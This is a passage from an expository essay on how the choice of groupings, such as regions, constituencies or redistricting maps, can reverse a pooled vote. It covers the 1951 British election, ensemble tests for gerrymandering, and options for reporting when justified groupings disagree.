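In large populations, almost any reversal looks extreme by this standard. Suppose 51% of a million people want something, and they form 101 random groups of about 10,000. The yes vote in a group has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so only about 2% of groups would vote no. A random grouping would practically never reverse the result, but real groupings sometimes do, as in the British election of 1951. According to Feix and colleagues, Labour won 48.7% of the votes and 295 seats, while the Conservatives won 48.0% and 321 seats.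 If voters had been assigned to constituencies at random, Labour would almost certainly have won. That such a result is rare among random groupings is not evidence that anyone rigged the constituencies.

A better comparison uses only groupings that could have been real alternatives. Experts on American electoral districts generate thousands of random maps that meet the legal requirements and calculate how many seats each party would have won under each map. *Recombination* (2019) describes the aim as comparing a plan with alternatives that follow the same rules, with the same geography and pattern of votes. *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021) explains that if a plan is an extreme outlier, this may indicate that someone drew it with a further goal, such as helping one party. When *Spanning Trees and Redistricting* (2022) appeared, experts had used such evidence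 in at least 11 court cases since the 2020 census. The paper stresses that the argument depends on knowing how likely the method is to draw each map.

The share of groupings that reverse the pooled result can depend heavily on which groupings are allowed. Suppose regions 4 and 5 are islands that must remain separate, so that only the nine people in regions 1 to 3 can be regrouped. Of the 280 ways to regroup them, 90 reverse the pooled result, which raises the share from 5.4% to 32.1% with the same regions and votes. *Complexity and Geometry of Sampling Connected Graph Partitions* (2019) warns that it is easy to invent a distribution that makes any chosen plan look like an outlier. A report should therefore state how the random groupings were drawn and under which restrictions.

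A result can be typical and still be unfair. *Gerrymandering metrics* (2018) considers the case in which every possible plan consists of districts that split 60–40. The 40% win no seats under any of them, so this result is completely typical when compared with random plans.

### When justified groupings disagree

If the groupings on the list give different results, a report can say that the result is not settled. This suits a decision that can wait, and it resembles Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should do nothing where volitions do not cohere. But doing nothing has the same effect as rejecting the proposal, so the rule favours people who like things as they are. They could also block any proposal by adding another grouping with a plausible reason, unless the list was closed before anyone knew the answers.

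If a decision cannot wait, people can fall back on a partition-independent rule. With full counts from each region, the answer for the fifteen people is no. They also need to choose the fallback before anyone knows the answers, because these rules can disagree. If one supporter anywhere were enough to pass the proposal, the same fifteen people would adopt it.

The remaining option is to defend one grouping openly. An official could announce that the proposal passes because three of the five regions want it and the regions have to carry it out. The official should add that nine of the fifteen people oppose it and that it would also fail in a count by age band. Others can then challenge the reason for counting by region, for example by asking why regions 4 and 5 should have to carry out something that all their residents oppose.

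That challenge may show that no common decision is needed. If each region can carry out the proposal separately, and people care only about their own region, regions 1 to 3 can adopt it while regions 4 and 5 do not. Three people would be disappointed, compared with six if no region adopted it and nine if all did.
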